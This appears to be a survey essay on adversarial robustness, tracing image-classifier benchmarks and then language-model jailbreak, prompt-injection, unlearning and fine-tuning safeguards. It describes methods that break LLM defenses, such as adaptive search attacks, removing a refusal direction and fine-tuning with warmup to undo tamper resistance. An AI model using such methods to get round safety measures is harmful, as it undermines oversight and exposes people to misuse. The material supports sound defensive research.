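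AutoAttack grew into RobustBench, a public leaderboard where anyone with a better attack can also submit a lower score for a listed model. According to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, the leaderboard normally excludes models that use randomness or run an optimization loop, because such defenses often only mask gradients. It makes an exception for models with a provable guarantee.

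AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One defense from 2021 scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once someone added attacks computed on the model the defense was built from. Another entry on RobustBench suggests the test can be very accurate. Its designers proved that the model withstands every allowed change on 32.24% of the test images, and it scored 32.64% under AutoAttack, so no future attack can lower that score by more than 0.4 points. However, proving robustness at this attack size came with a large loss of accuracy, as the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly.

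### Robust accuracy since 2018

The table tracks the record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The figures come from RobustBench, and each robust accuracy is the lowest anyone has reported to it for that model.

| Year | Main addition to adversarial training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | none (ordinary training) | 94.78% | 0% |
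| 2018 | the original method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | a loss that balances ordinary and robust accuracy | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | extra photographs without labels | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | more varied training images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | a modified network design | 93.27% | 71.07% |
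| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The record for accuracy under attack rose by almost 22 percentage points between 2018 and late 2020, and by 8 points over the next three and a half years. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini recalled that the early results had made him optimistic, because a line through them would have reached about 90% by the time he spoke. He called the slower progress that followed a plateau, which is slightly harsh, since the share of test images that the best model gets wrong under attack fell from 34% to 26% after 2020. But the later gains came largely from enormous amounts of synthetic data rather than a new idea about robustness.

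*DIGN* (November 2026) reports 76.11% under AutoAttack, which would be a new record, but it is too early to count it as one. The defense adds noise that changes how the model's gradients respond, and several defenses in the previous section looked strong for the same reason until someone attacked them adaptively. The leaderboard's second-placed model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack before a stronger attack cut it to 73.10%.

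Robust models also remain worse at the ordinary task. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 of them with the best models trained without any defense. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended model gets 99.5% of photographs right, while the ten most robust models average 93.65%, which means they make about thirteen times as many errors when nobody is attacking. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, the best entry on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy. Its ordinary accuracy is 75.22%, compared with 96.08% for the best undefended model.

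Human accuracy is the obvious standard of comparison, but few researchers have measured it on the same images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had three members of their team label the 2,629 attacked test images that their record-setting model got wrong. On average, the three labelled about 64% of them correctly. If they had also correctly labelled every image the model got right, human accuracy would be 90.46%, compared with 73.71% for the model.

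This is a rough estimate from three people who knew the project. It doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the model and not the people looking at the pictures. People often failed because the altered image no longer fit its original label. The researchers judged that this was true of 727 images. Some of these were unrecognizable, and about two fifths showed a different object clearly enough that most of the human judges chose the same new label as the model. A model that gives such an image its new label is arguably right, but the benchmark marks it wrong. Without the 727 images, the model scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%.

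### Why progress slowed

Bartoldson and colleagues had set their record while testing whether adversarial training simply needed more resources. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments, and some depend on how realistic the synthetic images were. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but *E* does not, so it limits what this kind of training can achieve.

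The formula helped improve networks of practical size. It indicated that the previous record holder was too large and trained on too little data, and a network less than a third of that size scored about a point higher with the same amount of computation. Extrapolated to unlimited resources and perfectly realistic images, the formula predicted a ceiling near 90%, close to the human estimate. Reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the paper's own record model. That many operations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

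The exact figure deserves little weight because it extends a curve hundreds of millions of times beyond the largest run. It also covers only one family of networks and one training method. The researchers concluded that further progress would need better algorithms and network designs, and a benchmark that excludes images that no longer match their labels.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked for the obstacle inside the networks. They asked what, besides pictures of cats, a network would confidently classify as a cat. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident in "cat", saved the image and repeated the process many times. Then they measured the number of independent directions in which the saved images varied. That number is 1 if the images differ only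 in overall brightness, and 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, if every pixel value varies freely.

The set of images that an ordinary network assigns to one category had about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of any one category had about 10. Nearly everything such a network would accept as a cat looks like static to a person. These images fill so much of the space of possible pictures that any photograph of a dog is very close to one of them, so an attacker needs to change the photograph only slightly to make the network classify it as a cat.

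If this explanation is right, more robust networks should accept a narrower range of images. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 networks of varying robustness and found that they did. In the most robust ones, the number of directions fell from 3,060 to about 250, which is still about 25 times the figure for real photographs. For a few categories, the process applied to these networks produced recognizable images, including dogs and horses. On this account, progress stalled because adversarial training narrows the range only as a side effect, and most of the narrowing remains to be done.

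The evidence for this is a correlation. None of the networks' designers had tried to reduce this number, so the study doesn't show whether reducing it directly would make a network robust. The 90% threshold may also affect the robust networks' numbers. These networks are usually only 60–70% confident even about pictures they get right, so the threshold selects images that are unusually extreme for them. Other explanations are also possible. For example, Salvatore and colleagues discuss theoretical results that some adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions.

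### The comparison with cryptography

In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compared this record with that of cryptography. The US government called for a new standard cipher in 1997, and less than six years later the winner, AES, was in his words "basically perfect". After more than six years of work on adversarial robustness, researchers were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break.

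The comparison with AES is a little unfair. The designers of AES could draw on decades of work on earlier ciphers. They could also choose any scrambling procedure, as long as an outsider could learn nothing from the output, and add extra rounds as a safety margin. The designer of a classifier has to match human judgment about pictures, which nobody can write down as a formula. Confidence in AES, like confidence in adversarial training, also rests largely on years of failed attacks rather than on a proof.

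The difference in margin between cryptography and machine learning is much harder to explain away. In another talk, *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini asked whether the field was where cryptography had been in the 1990s and answered "Maybe not". He used a scale borrowed from the computer scientist David Evans. Cryptographers expect an attack on a good cipher to succeed with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, and consider the cipher broken if someone raises that to 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, a good defense lets about half of attacks succeed (2⁻¹), and people call it broken when all of them do. The best CIFAR-10 model now gets 26% of images wrong under attack, or about 2⁻², so a decade of work has achieved about two of the 128 halvings in attack success that cryptographers expect from a good cipher.

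Carlini thought a better parallel was cryptography before Claude Shannon, the mathematician who gave secrecy a formal definition in the 1940s. The 727 mislabeled pictures support this view, because the limit of 8/255 was supposed to stand for "a change that leaves the picture the same to a person", and for those pictures it doesn't. The researchers' problem was precise only because they defined it with a rule that approximates what they cared about. A later section discusses whether they should have worked on it for so long.

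### Gains outside the benchmark

Carlini thinks the field achieved something. In the 2022 talk, he said that researchers had become very good at evaluating defenses correctly if they try hard, and that certified robustness on ImageNet was the result that had surprised him most. The progress in evaluation is probably more valuable. In 2016, a designer could test a defense against one existing attack and publish the result. Today, anyone who wants to check an image defense has a free standard test, a list of warning signs and worked examples of how earlier defenses failed.

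Researchers can also use the models themselves. RobustBench distributes more than 80 that load with a line of code, and Salvatore and colleagues took their models from this collection. The project's organizers list studies that found uses for robust models outside security, such as adapting a network to a new task or making its decisions easier to interpret.

Some of the same researchers then turned to language models. In 2023, a group including Carlini and Zico Kolter, one of the inventors of the smoothing guarantee above, published an automated jailbreak that adapts the image attack to text, using a model's gradients to choose which words to add to a request. Carlini and colleagues also continued to distrust failed attacks, and built test cases with known solutions for chatbots.

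The ability to check a defense quickly did not carry over from image classifiers to language models. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he didn't think anyone in the world could check a language-model defense the way he could check one for images.

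## Did defenses for language models repeat the failures?

Defenses for language models have mostly repeated the failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In 2024, other researchers had already undone more ambitious protections of two kinds, one meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a model and the other to stop people from retraining a model to misbehave. However, some newer models resist more attacks, even without an added defense.

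Nasr's team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, included Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had both broken many image defenses. They found that designers usually tested a language-model defense on a fixed list of known attacks or ran an automated attack built for another purpose. They called this "strictly worse" than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier. That seems too harsh, since the designers of defensive distillation, an image defense, first tested it against a single existing attack. But both groups made the mistake of relying on existing attacks instead of designing new ones to break their own defenses.

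### The twelve defenses and the four attackers

Nasr and colleagues chose recent defenses that covered a wide range of techniques. The twelve are not a random sample, so we can't infer from them what share of all defenses would fail. The automated tests also left out systems that fix their plan of action before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks could not have succeeded on most of the chosen tasks. A later section covers that design.

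Three of the twelve defenses only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of it. RPO adds text that a program has optimized to block jailbreaks.

Another three defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks. Four more (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are filters, separate models that label text as safe or unsafe.

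The last two defenses rely on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs an assistant twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the text, not the user.

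The attackers all worked in roughly the same way. They proposed an attack, scored the result, kept what looked promising and tried again. They differed in how they came up with the next attempt:

- **Gradient attacks** carry the image method over to text. They are unreliable there, and the team used one only against RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write attacks. It gets five tries per session, sees how the defended system responds, and has its weights adjusted toward whatever scored well.
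- **Search** keeps a pool of promising attacks and has a language model rewrite them. A second model scores each result from 1 to 10. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.
- **Human testers** took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The team gave the automated attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

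### Results under adaptive attack

Eight of the defenses were tested against the search attack on AgentDojo. AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks in which an assistant uses tools such as email and calendars while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. The table covers the seven defenses that can be added to an existing model, which in these tests was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "fixed attack" is a single template that comes with AgentDojo.

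| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. Its designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

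Nasr and colleagues report that attack success against Spotlighting rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to above 95% under search. The 1% makes Spotlighting look better than it was, because it comes from a run on MetaSecAlign, a model that already had its own protection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely affected even the fixed attack.

PIGuard held up best, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Some of its apparent robustness may therefore come from blocking harmless material. The successful injections often presented the attacker's task as a routine step required before the assistant could finish the user's task. A filter strict enough to catch these would also block many genuine office messages.

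The remaining four defenses did no better on their own benchmarks. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and against StruQ in every case the team tried. Data Sentinel's designers tuned it with adaptive attackers in mind, but the attacker could still make the model do a different task from the one the user set, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

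Several of these failures have close parallels in the image research. Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2017 that an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector together, and the same approach worked on the text filters. Image researchers had also learned that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect a model from new ones. MELON did not meet the old rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure when its design is public. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with it.

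Circuit Breakers had looked like one of the stronger defenses. This training method pushes a model's internal activity in an unrelated direction whenever the model begins to produce harmful content, which interrupts the answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) tested the method against known jailbreaks and an embedding attack, which directly changes the numbers that represent words inside the model. The embedding attack succeeded only 15.7% of the time on one protected model and 9.6% on the other.

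A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) raised both figures to 100% with three simple changes, including a better-tuned optimizer and sampling several answers per attack instead of one. The attack requires access to the model's internals, and it also succeeded every time on three models without the defense. On its own, this result showed only that Circuit Breakers couldn't stop an unusually powerful attacker. Nasr and colleagues' result is more damaging because their attack also succeeded 100% of the time and consisted of ordinary text.

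### People against automated search

The human testers succeeded in all 29 scenarios that they and the search attack both attempted, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. In image research, by contrast, a simple program finds errors better than any person could. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence that a defense works for language models than for image models.

The comparison favors the people, however. The 100% counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one, while the search ran once per scenario. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search beat the other two. The result shows that a motivated crowd outperforms one run of the search, but not that a typical expert would.

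Attacks on language models are also harder to score than attacks on image models. In an early test of StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which earned a high score without defeating the defense. The team therefore checked all of its successful attacks by hand.

The researchers tested most of the defenses one at a time, although a developer can combine several. The exception was MetaSecAlign, which they also ran with each of the seven add-on defenses. Against the best combination, MetaSecAlign with PIGuard, the search still succeeded 64% of the time. Success rates on different benchmarks can't be compared, so the study doesn't show, for example, that Circuit Breakers is weaker than MELON.

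### Knowledge that stayed in the model

Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that a jailbreak has nothing to extract. RMU, the leading method in 2024, trained a model so that text about hazardous subjects filled its internal activity with noise. It was meant to leave the model's handling of other subjects unchanged.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei et al., 2024) tested whether RMU had really removed the knowledge. It used 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology from the WMDP benchmark, where guessing scores 25%. RMU had reduced a small open model's accuracy on these questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, while lowering its score on a test of general knowledge by only one point.

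They recovered the knowledge in several ways. The most successful was to find the average difference at each layer between the model's internal activity before and after unlearning, then remove that component while the model ran. This raised accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above its level before unlearning. They had not changed the weights, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

Accuracy also rose to 61.6% after the model was fine-tuned (trained a little further) on only ten examples from the material that unlearning was supposed to leave intact. Ten harmless examples could not have taught the model that much dangerous biology.

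RMU had resisted GCG, the gradient-based jailbreak from 2023, in its designers' tests. Łucki and colleagues explain that the noise interferes with the signal GCG needs. This is much like gradient masking. They adapted GCG to avoid triggering the noise and found a short prefix to the questions that raised accuracy to 53.9%.

RMU's designers had claimed protection only against people without access to the weights, and had reported that fine-tuning could undo it. Picking the right option also doesn't show that a model can give useful help. With some of the adapted texts, the model held a normal conversation again but often gave confident wrong answers. The experiments do refute the idea that unlearning had erased the knowledge. Ordinary refusal training, which isn't meant to erase knowledge, gave similar results, with 27.9% accuracy before the attacks and 57.0% after fine-tuning on ten harmless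 examples.

A rival method, NPO, was somewhat harder to reverse. Ten harmless examples raised accuracy only to 52.7%, but a thousand fully restored the knowledge, as they did for RMU and refusal training. NPO had also lowered the model's general-knowledge score by six points.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calls this the biggest leap so far in making open models resist tampering, but still describes the barriers as "frighteningly low".

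### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Filters and account bans don't help, because the user runs the model on their own computer. Some researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards into the weights that further training can't easily remove.

One such method is TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and adjusts the weights so that the model stays safe afterwards. This resembles adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker changes the weights instead of the input. The paper tested TAR against 28 fine-tuning attacks and reported that it could withstand up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

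In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first released in 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) began by rerunning three of the same attacks five times each. They used the designers' code, model and settings, and changed only the random seed, the number that determines chance events such as the order of the training examples. They again measured accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

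The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely, leaving accuracy at about 25%, and that the third raised it to about 45%. In the new tests, the best of five runs exceeded 60% for each attack, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so they were not errors. The attacks' success varied from run to run, and the original figures came from less successful runs.

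The same thing happened with RepNoise, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful material. Its designers tested it without shuffling the training examples, so they got the same result every time. With shuffling, the most damaging of five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one at two of the three learning rates tested.

Qi and colleagues then looked at why TAR stopped some attacks. The gradients were very large in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which seems to have changed the weights so much that the attack ruined the model instead of restoring its knowledge. An attacker can avoid this with warmup, a routine technique that starts with a very small step size and increases it gradually. The attack succeeded consistently when warmup lasted 100 steps instead of 30 and the step size shrank again later. Exploding gradients had protected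 some image defenses in the same superficial way.

The original report also averaged the results over all 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. The average is misleading because an attacker can use whichever attack works. One of the 28 used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It had already largely defeated TAR in the designers' own tests, but they gave this result little emphasis.

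In the published version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning. That is close to what independent testers have found for such safeguards generally. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *TamperBench* that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the most that others have confirmed is several hundred.

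Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of which had added defenses, and searched for the most effective settings for each attack on each model. They counted only attacks that left the model's general knowledge mostly intact. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defense TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on a general-knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.

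An attacker may not need fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, removed from the model's weights a single direction associated with refusal. On one set of harmful requests, this raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM, a safeguard designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. The rate rose from 5% to 26% for TAR, another safeguard, and from 13% to 85% for the same model with neither. They counted a request as a success if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

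TAR therefore provided some protection in both studies. Like the image defense that lasted, TAR recomputes its attacks during training, which may matter. If so, this approach reduced the models' abilities much more than it did for images.

### Models that resist more attacks

Differences between the models themselves are the best evidence that the failures did not simply repeat. Nasr and colleagues ran the same tests on GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. The fixed attack never worked on it, even without a defense. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its successes typically took 58 queries instead of 13.

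Spotlighting, which did nothing for Gemini, reduced the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. This suggests that prompting defenses can add some robustness for this model, though results varied a lot between runs and the team ran the search only once per scenario. The team nevertheless concluded that prompting defenses add none. They believed that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

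In the human competition, no more than 2.4% of the attacks submitted against GPT-5 models succeeded in any of the published comparisons, while up to 44% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model. The organizers report that participants still beat every challenge.

Reasoning may account for some of the improvement. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more of this reasoning makes a model harder to fool. Wojciech Zaremba, who had helped discover adversarial examples in 2013, was now at OpenAI.

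The experiments used two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In many of the tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked part of the prompt, which the attacker controlled. The attacker might try to make it answer "42" regardless of the problem. One attack filled the marked part with many examples of the wrong behavior. In another, a language model revised its attack after each failure, up to 25 times.

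More reasoning usually helped. As the model reasoned longer, the success rate of the attack that used many examples fell toward zero for every number of examples tested. The success rate of attacks that planted instructions in a web page also fell to zero in most tests. Unlike adversarial training, extra reasoning also tends to make a model better at its ordinary task.

In one important exception, a language model that was free to reword harmful requests found a successful wording within a few attempts, no matter how long the target model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues mainly blame the scoring. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose from a request and received general information that OpenAI's rules allow, which the automatic grader then counted as a violation. They may be right, but the rule "don't give help that could be misused" is unclear in a way that "ignore the marked text"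 isn't, and reasoning can't solve that problem.

An attacker who could freely set the model's internal word representations also succeeded nearly every time. Some prompts could reduce how much the smaller model reasoned, which made it easier to fool.

Later studies found limits to this result. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that extra reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but only when the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the reasoning was visible, more of it consistently made the models easier to attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, so it may work better as an addition to other protections than as a replacement for them.

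### What the gains mean for a persistent attacker

OpenAI's study also included forty human testers, who tried to make o1-preview break its content rules without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest reasoning level, close to 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest.

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

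$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An average of 11.0 attempts corresponds to a *p* of about 9%, and 22.6 attempts to about 4%.

| Attempts | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 4% |
| 10 | 61% | 36% |
| 100 | over 99% | 99% |

The calculation probably underestimates how often attacks succeed, because real attackers learn from their failures and share what works. Even so, it shows why people can look at the same data and disagree about whether there has been progress. Extra reasoning roughly halves an attacker's chance of succeeding in one or a few tries, but barely changes it over a hundred tries.

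Most of the improvement so far has been in the average case. Fixed attacks that once worked on leading models now often fail, and new ones take more effort to find. The arithmetic and web-page tests come closest to showing worst-case progress, because the attack success rate fell toward zero even as the attacker did more, but they cover only clear rules and a limited set of attacks. None of these studies found a defense that reliably holds against a capable person who can choose any attack and keep trying.

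The value of the average-case gains depends on how many tries an attacker gets. A company that notices failed attempts and closes the account after ten benefits a great deal from a model that is harder to fool. A developer who publishes the weights can't limit attempts, so it benefits less.

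## Did researchers choose the wrong problem?

The small-perturbation problem was a reasonable place to start, but researchers stayed with it long after they had reason to doubt that solutions would work against real attacks. Some critics say the problem was too artificial, because real attackers don't need to keep their changes invisible. Others say it was too hard, because the attacker knows everything about the model and may change every pixel. Critics of the researchers who moved on to language models say their new problems are too vague to solve.

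### An attacker nobody could find

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to use changes too small to see, and found none. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped define the small-perturbation problem four years earlier. By 2018, well over fifty papers had proposed defenses for that problem, and many described the work as security research.

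Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by the limits they actually face:

| What the attacker's input must do | Example |
|---|---|
| look identical to a given original | none found |
| keep the content of a given original | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| avoid looking or sounding suspicious | hiding a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement |
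| contain something in particular | sending spam or malware |
| nothing in particular | unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

Attackers often don't need to make their changes subtle. People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind a cropped picture, and a spammer can write a new message from scratch. Papers on defenses often mentioned self-driving cars that misread a subtly altered stop sign, but someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Car designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down.

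The paper also describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures and waits for a mistake. Adversarial training makes this attack more effective because it raises the error rate on unaltered pictures. In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, the attack would have succeeded more than two and a half times as often against the adversarially trained network as against the ordinary one.

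Goodfellow added a dissent on this point. Ordinary test sets contain no attackers, he argued, so designers should estimate how often attacks will occur and choose a model accordingly. If every mistake is equally costly, a defended model makes fewer of them when the share of inputs that come from attackers exceeds

$$p = \frac{c_u - c_d}{(c_u - c_d) + (r_d - r_u)}$$

Here *c* is accuracy on ordinary inputs and *r* is robust accuracy, for the undefended model (*u*) and the defended one (*d*). The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of 2018 had 87.14% ordinary and 44.04% robust accuracy, compared with 94.78% and 0% for an ordinary network. The defended model was therefore the better choice only if attackers supplied more than about 15% of the pictures. For the 2024 record holder, the threshold is about 7%, even compared with the best undefended model, if that model gets every attacked picture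 wrong. So the defenses have become easier to justify, but only against attackers who stay within the 8/255 limit.

In the same paper, Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' defense for handwritten digits, which had survived many attempts to break it within its limit. When they ignored the limit and altered only the background, leaving the digits easy to read, accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. This needed no access to the model, and half the time it caused an error within six tries.

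The result didn't surprise them, because the defense wasn't designed to withstand such changes. It matters because, according to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his coauthors had meant the small-perturbation problem as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would generalize. By 2018 the best solutions trained on the measure itself and seemed not to generalize to other kinds of attack. That was a good reason to look for another test, but most of the work on the benchmark came later.

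### What criminals do instead

Criminals do attack machine-learning systems, but apparently with cruder methods than those in research papers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about half of these to collect 100 that might have been built to fool it. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the name.

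None of these tricks requires a gradient, although the researchers concede that they can't prove how the attackers chose them. Their sample could also have missed the best attacks, because the detector forwarded only the pages it was unsure about, and a good adversarial example makes a model confidently wrong. Still, a gradient attack would have been hard to mount, since the attackers could not see inside the detector or get quick results from it.

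It would also have been unnecessary as long as simpler tricks worked. The head of AI at the security company Sophos asked why he should prioritize adversarial examples over the many attacks that were more common and already got past detection.

A phishing contest in 2021 shows how differently researchers and attackers may measure the effort an attack takes. Contestants altered ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners had planned to train an imitation of the detectors, as a research paper might, but this takes many queries and the rules rewarded using few. They used their knowledge of web pages instead and needed only 320 queries. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries but finished in 12 days, while the winning pair took 42 days.

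The winners' attack used far fewer queries, which is the usual research measure, but a criminal would probably prefer the other attack, which took a single person 12 days. The winners took 42 days, though this somewhat exaggerates the difference because they were also waiting to see what their rivals did.

Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked at companies such as Meta and Norton, then surveyed all 88 papers on attacks and defenses of this kind published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% reported tests on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusions. One in five reported experiments on a real machine-learning system. The survey left out machine-learning conferences such as ICLR, where many of the image defenses appeared.

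Attackers' past behavior is weak evidence about what they will do once the easy methods stop working. The complaint also applies much less to chatbots, whose users began looking for jailbreaks almost immediately.

### An attacker who knows everything

In his 2022 talk, Carlini gave three reasons for studying adversarial examples: to make models more robust in general, to make them withstand the worst possible attack, or to protect them from practical attacks. He wrote "we still have a chance!" beside only the last. In *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, Carlini (2024) concluded that a decade of research had produced impressive attacks and defenses but little practical impact. The largest models of the time used neither adversarial training nor randomized smoothing.

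If the worst case is out of reach, one reason is that the rules let the attacker change so much. The score of the linear classifier from the first section fell from +2 ("cat") to −2.8 ("dog") because the attacker could shift all 3,072 values. If the attacker could shift only 31 of them, about 1%, by the same amount each, the score would fall by about 0.05. Even changing those 31 values across the whole brightness range would lower the score by only about 1.5, so the label would still be "cat". Real networks behave only roughly like this.

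Gilmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that makes the worst case look even harder. On an artificial dataset with many dimensions, an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. The networks were already about as robust as their error rates allowed, so making them more robust required reducing a tiny error rate much further. Nobody had shown that the same holds for photographs. If it does, a defense that raises the ordinary error rate, as most image defenses do, also lowers the limit on how robust the model can be.

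Making the problem more realistic would make it easier in some ways and harder in others. A real attacker usually can't see the weights and may get only a few tries. A social media site, for example, might ban someone after the first forbidden upload. These limits help the defender, but a real attacker can also make large changes, as the lines drawn across the digits show. And when a developer publishes a model's weights, the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

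Difficulty alone is therefore a poor reason not to work on a problem. It is a better reason when solving an easier version would already be useful, as it often was here. A defense that only worked against attackers who couldn't see the weights and had ten tries would still have protected many real services. The standard rules gave researchers little reason to look for such a defense, since anyone with white-box access could have declared it broken.

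### Jailbreaks and the loss of a clear problem

Language models have brought real attackers. But in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that the field has replaced a precise problem it couldn't solve with several that it can't even state precisely. Their clearest example is jailbreaks.

One difficulty is defining success. Early studies checked a model's answer for certain phrases. Most now use another language model to judge whether the answer is harmful, so the definition of "harmful" depends on that model. It is also unclear what counts as an attack. If someone pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the model may produce harmful text, but the user learns nothing new.

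Attacks on chatbots also have no natural limit on what the attacker may change. In the image problem, the right answer depends on the input, so researchers had to limit the change for the problem to make sense. But a chatbot should withhold bomb instructions whatever the user types, so any text is a legitimate attack, and researchers have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit for comparing two defenses.

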